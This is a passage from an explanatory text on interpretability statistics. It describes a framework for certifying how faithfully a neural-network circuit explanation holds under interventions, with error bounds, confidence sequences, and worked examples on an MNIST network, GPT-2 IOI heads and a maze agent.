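Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a statistical framework that covers much of this list. The researcher first states how the inputs are sampled, how the interventions are sampled and how each test is scored. The quantity to estimate is then

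average score over the stated inputs and the stated interventions

Changing either sampling rule changes this quantity. Asiaee shows this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits and a reduced version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaces some of those units' values in both networks with their values on another image. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee doesn't report a comparison of zeros, means and resampled activations, but the same reasoning applies to them.

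#### Error bounds

For scores between 0 and 1 and a number of tests n fixed in advance, the simplest 95% bound in the framework is

margin of error = √(ln 40 / 2n)

The margin is 13.6 percentage points for 100 mazes and 43 points for the ten mazes in which the agent goes to the corner, so even a score of 0 out of 10 leaves a lot of uncertainty. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 738 mazes for each objective. If only a tenth of randomly drawn mazes lead the agent to the corner, the researcher would need to draw about 7,400 mazes or sample corner mazes separately.

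This formula isn't valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. For that case, Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which are error bounds that stay valid however often the researcher checks. In the experiments, a version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest version. The framework also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results so that they still estimate the original average.

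Such bounds cover only sampling error, and Asiaee says they don't guarantee that a score measures the right thing. In the cheese example, testing more mazes with means from training would tighten the bound around a misleading 100%.

The framework's test on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small shows a similar limit. Restoring just three name mover heads in a corrupted run recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour, and 110 tests were enough to certify a score above 90%. However precise the score is, high recovery from late heads isn't evidence that these three heads make up the whole circuit.

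The method also limits recovery scores to between 0 and 1. An ablation that leaves an agent wandering and one that sends it to a rival goal could therefore both score 0. Reporting what the agent did in each case would distinguish the two.

A full report on the invented agent could read: "We replaced all activations outside the cheese circuit with activations from the same maze with the corner walled off. The circuit matched 90 of 90 cheese choices (95% bound: 86–100%) and 0 of 10 corner choices (95% bound: 0–43%)."
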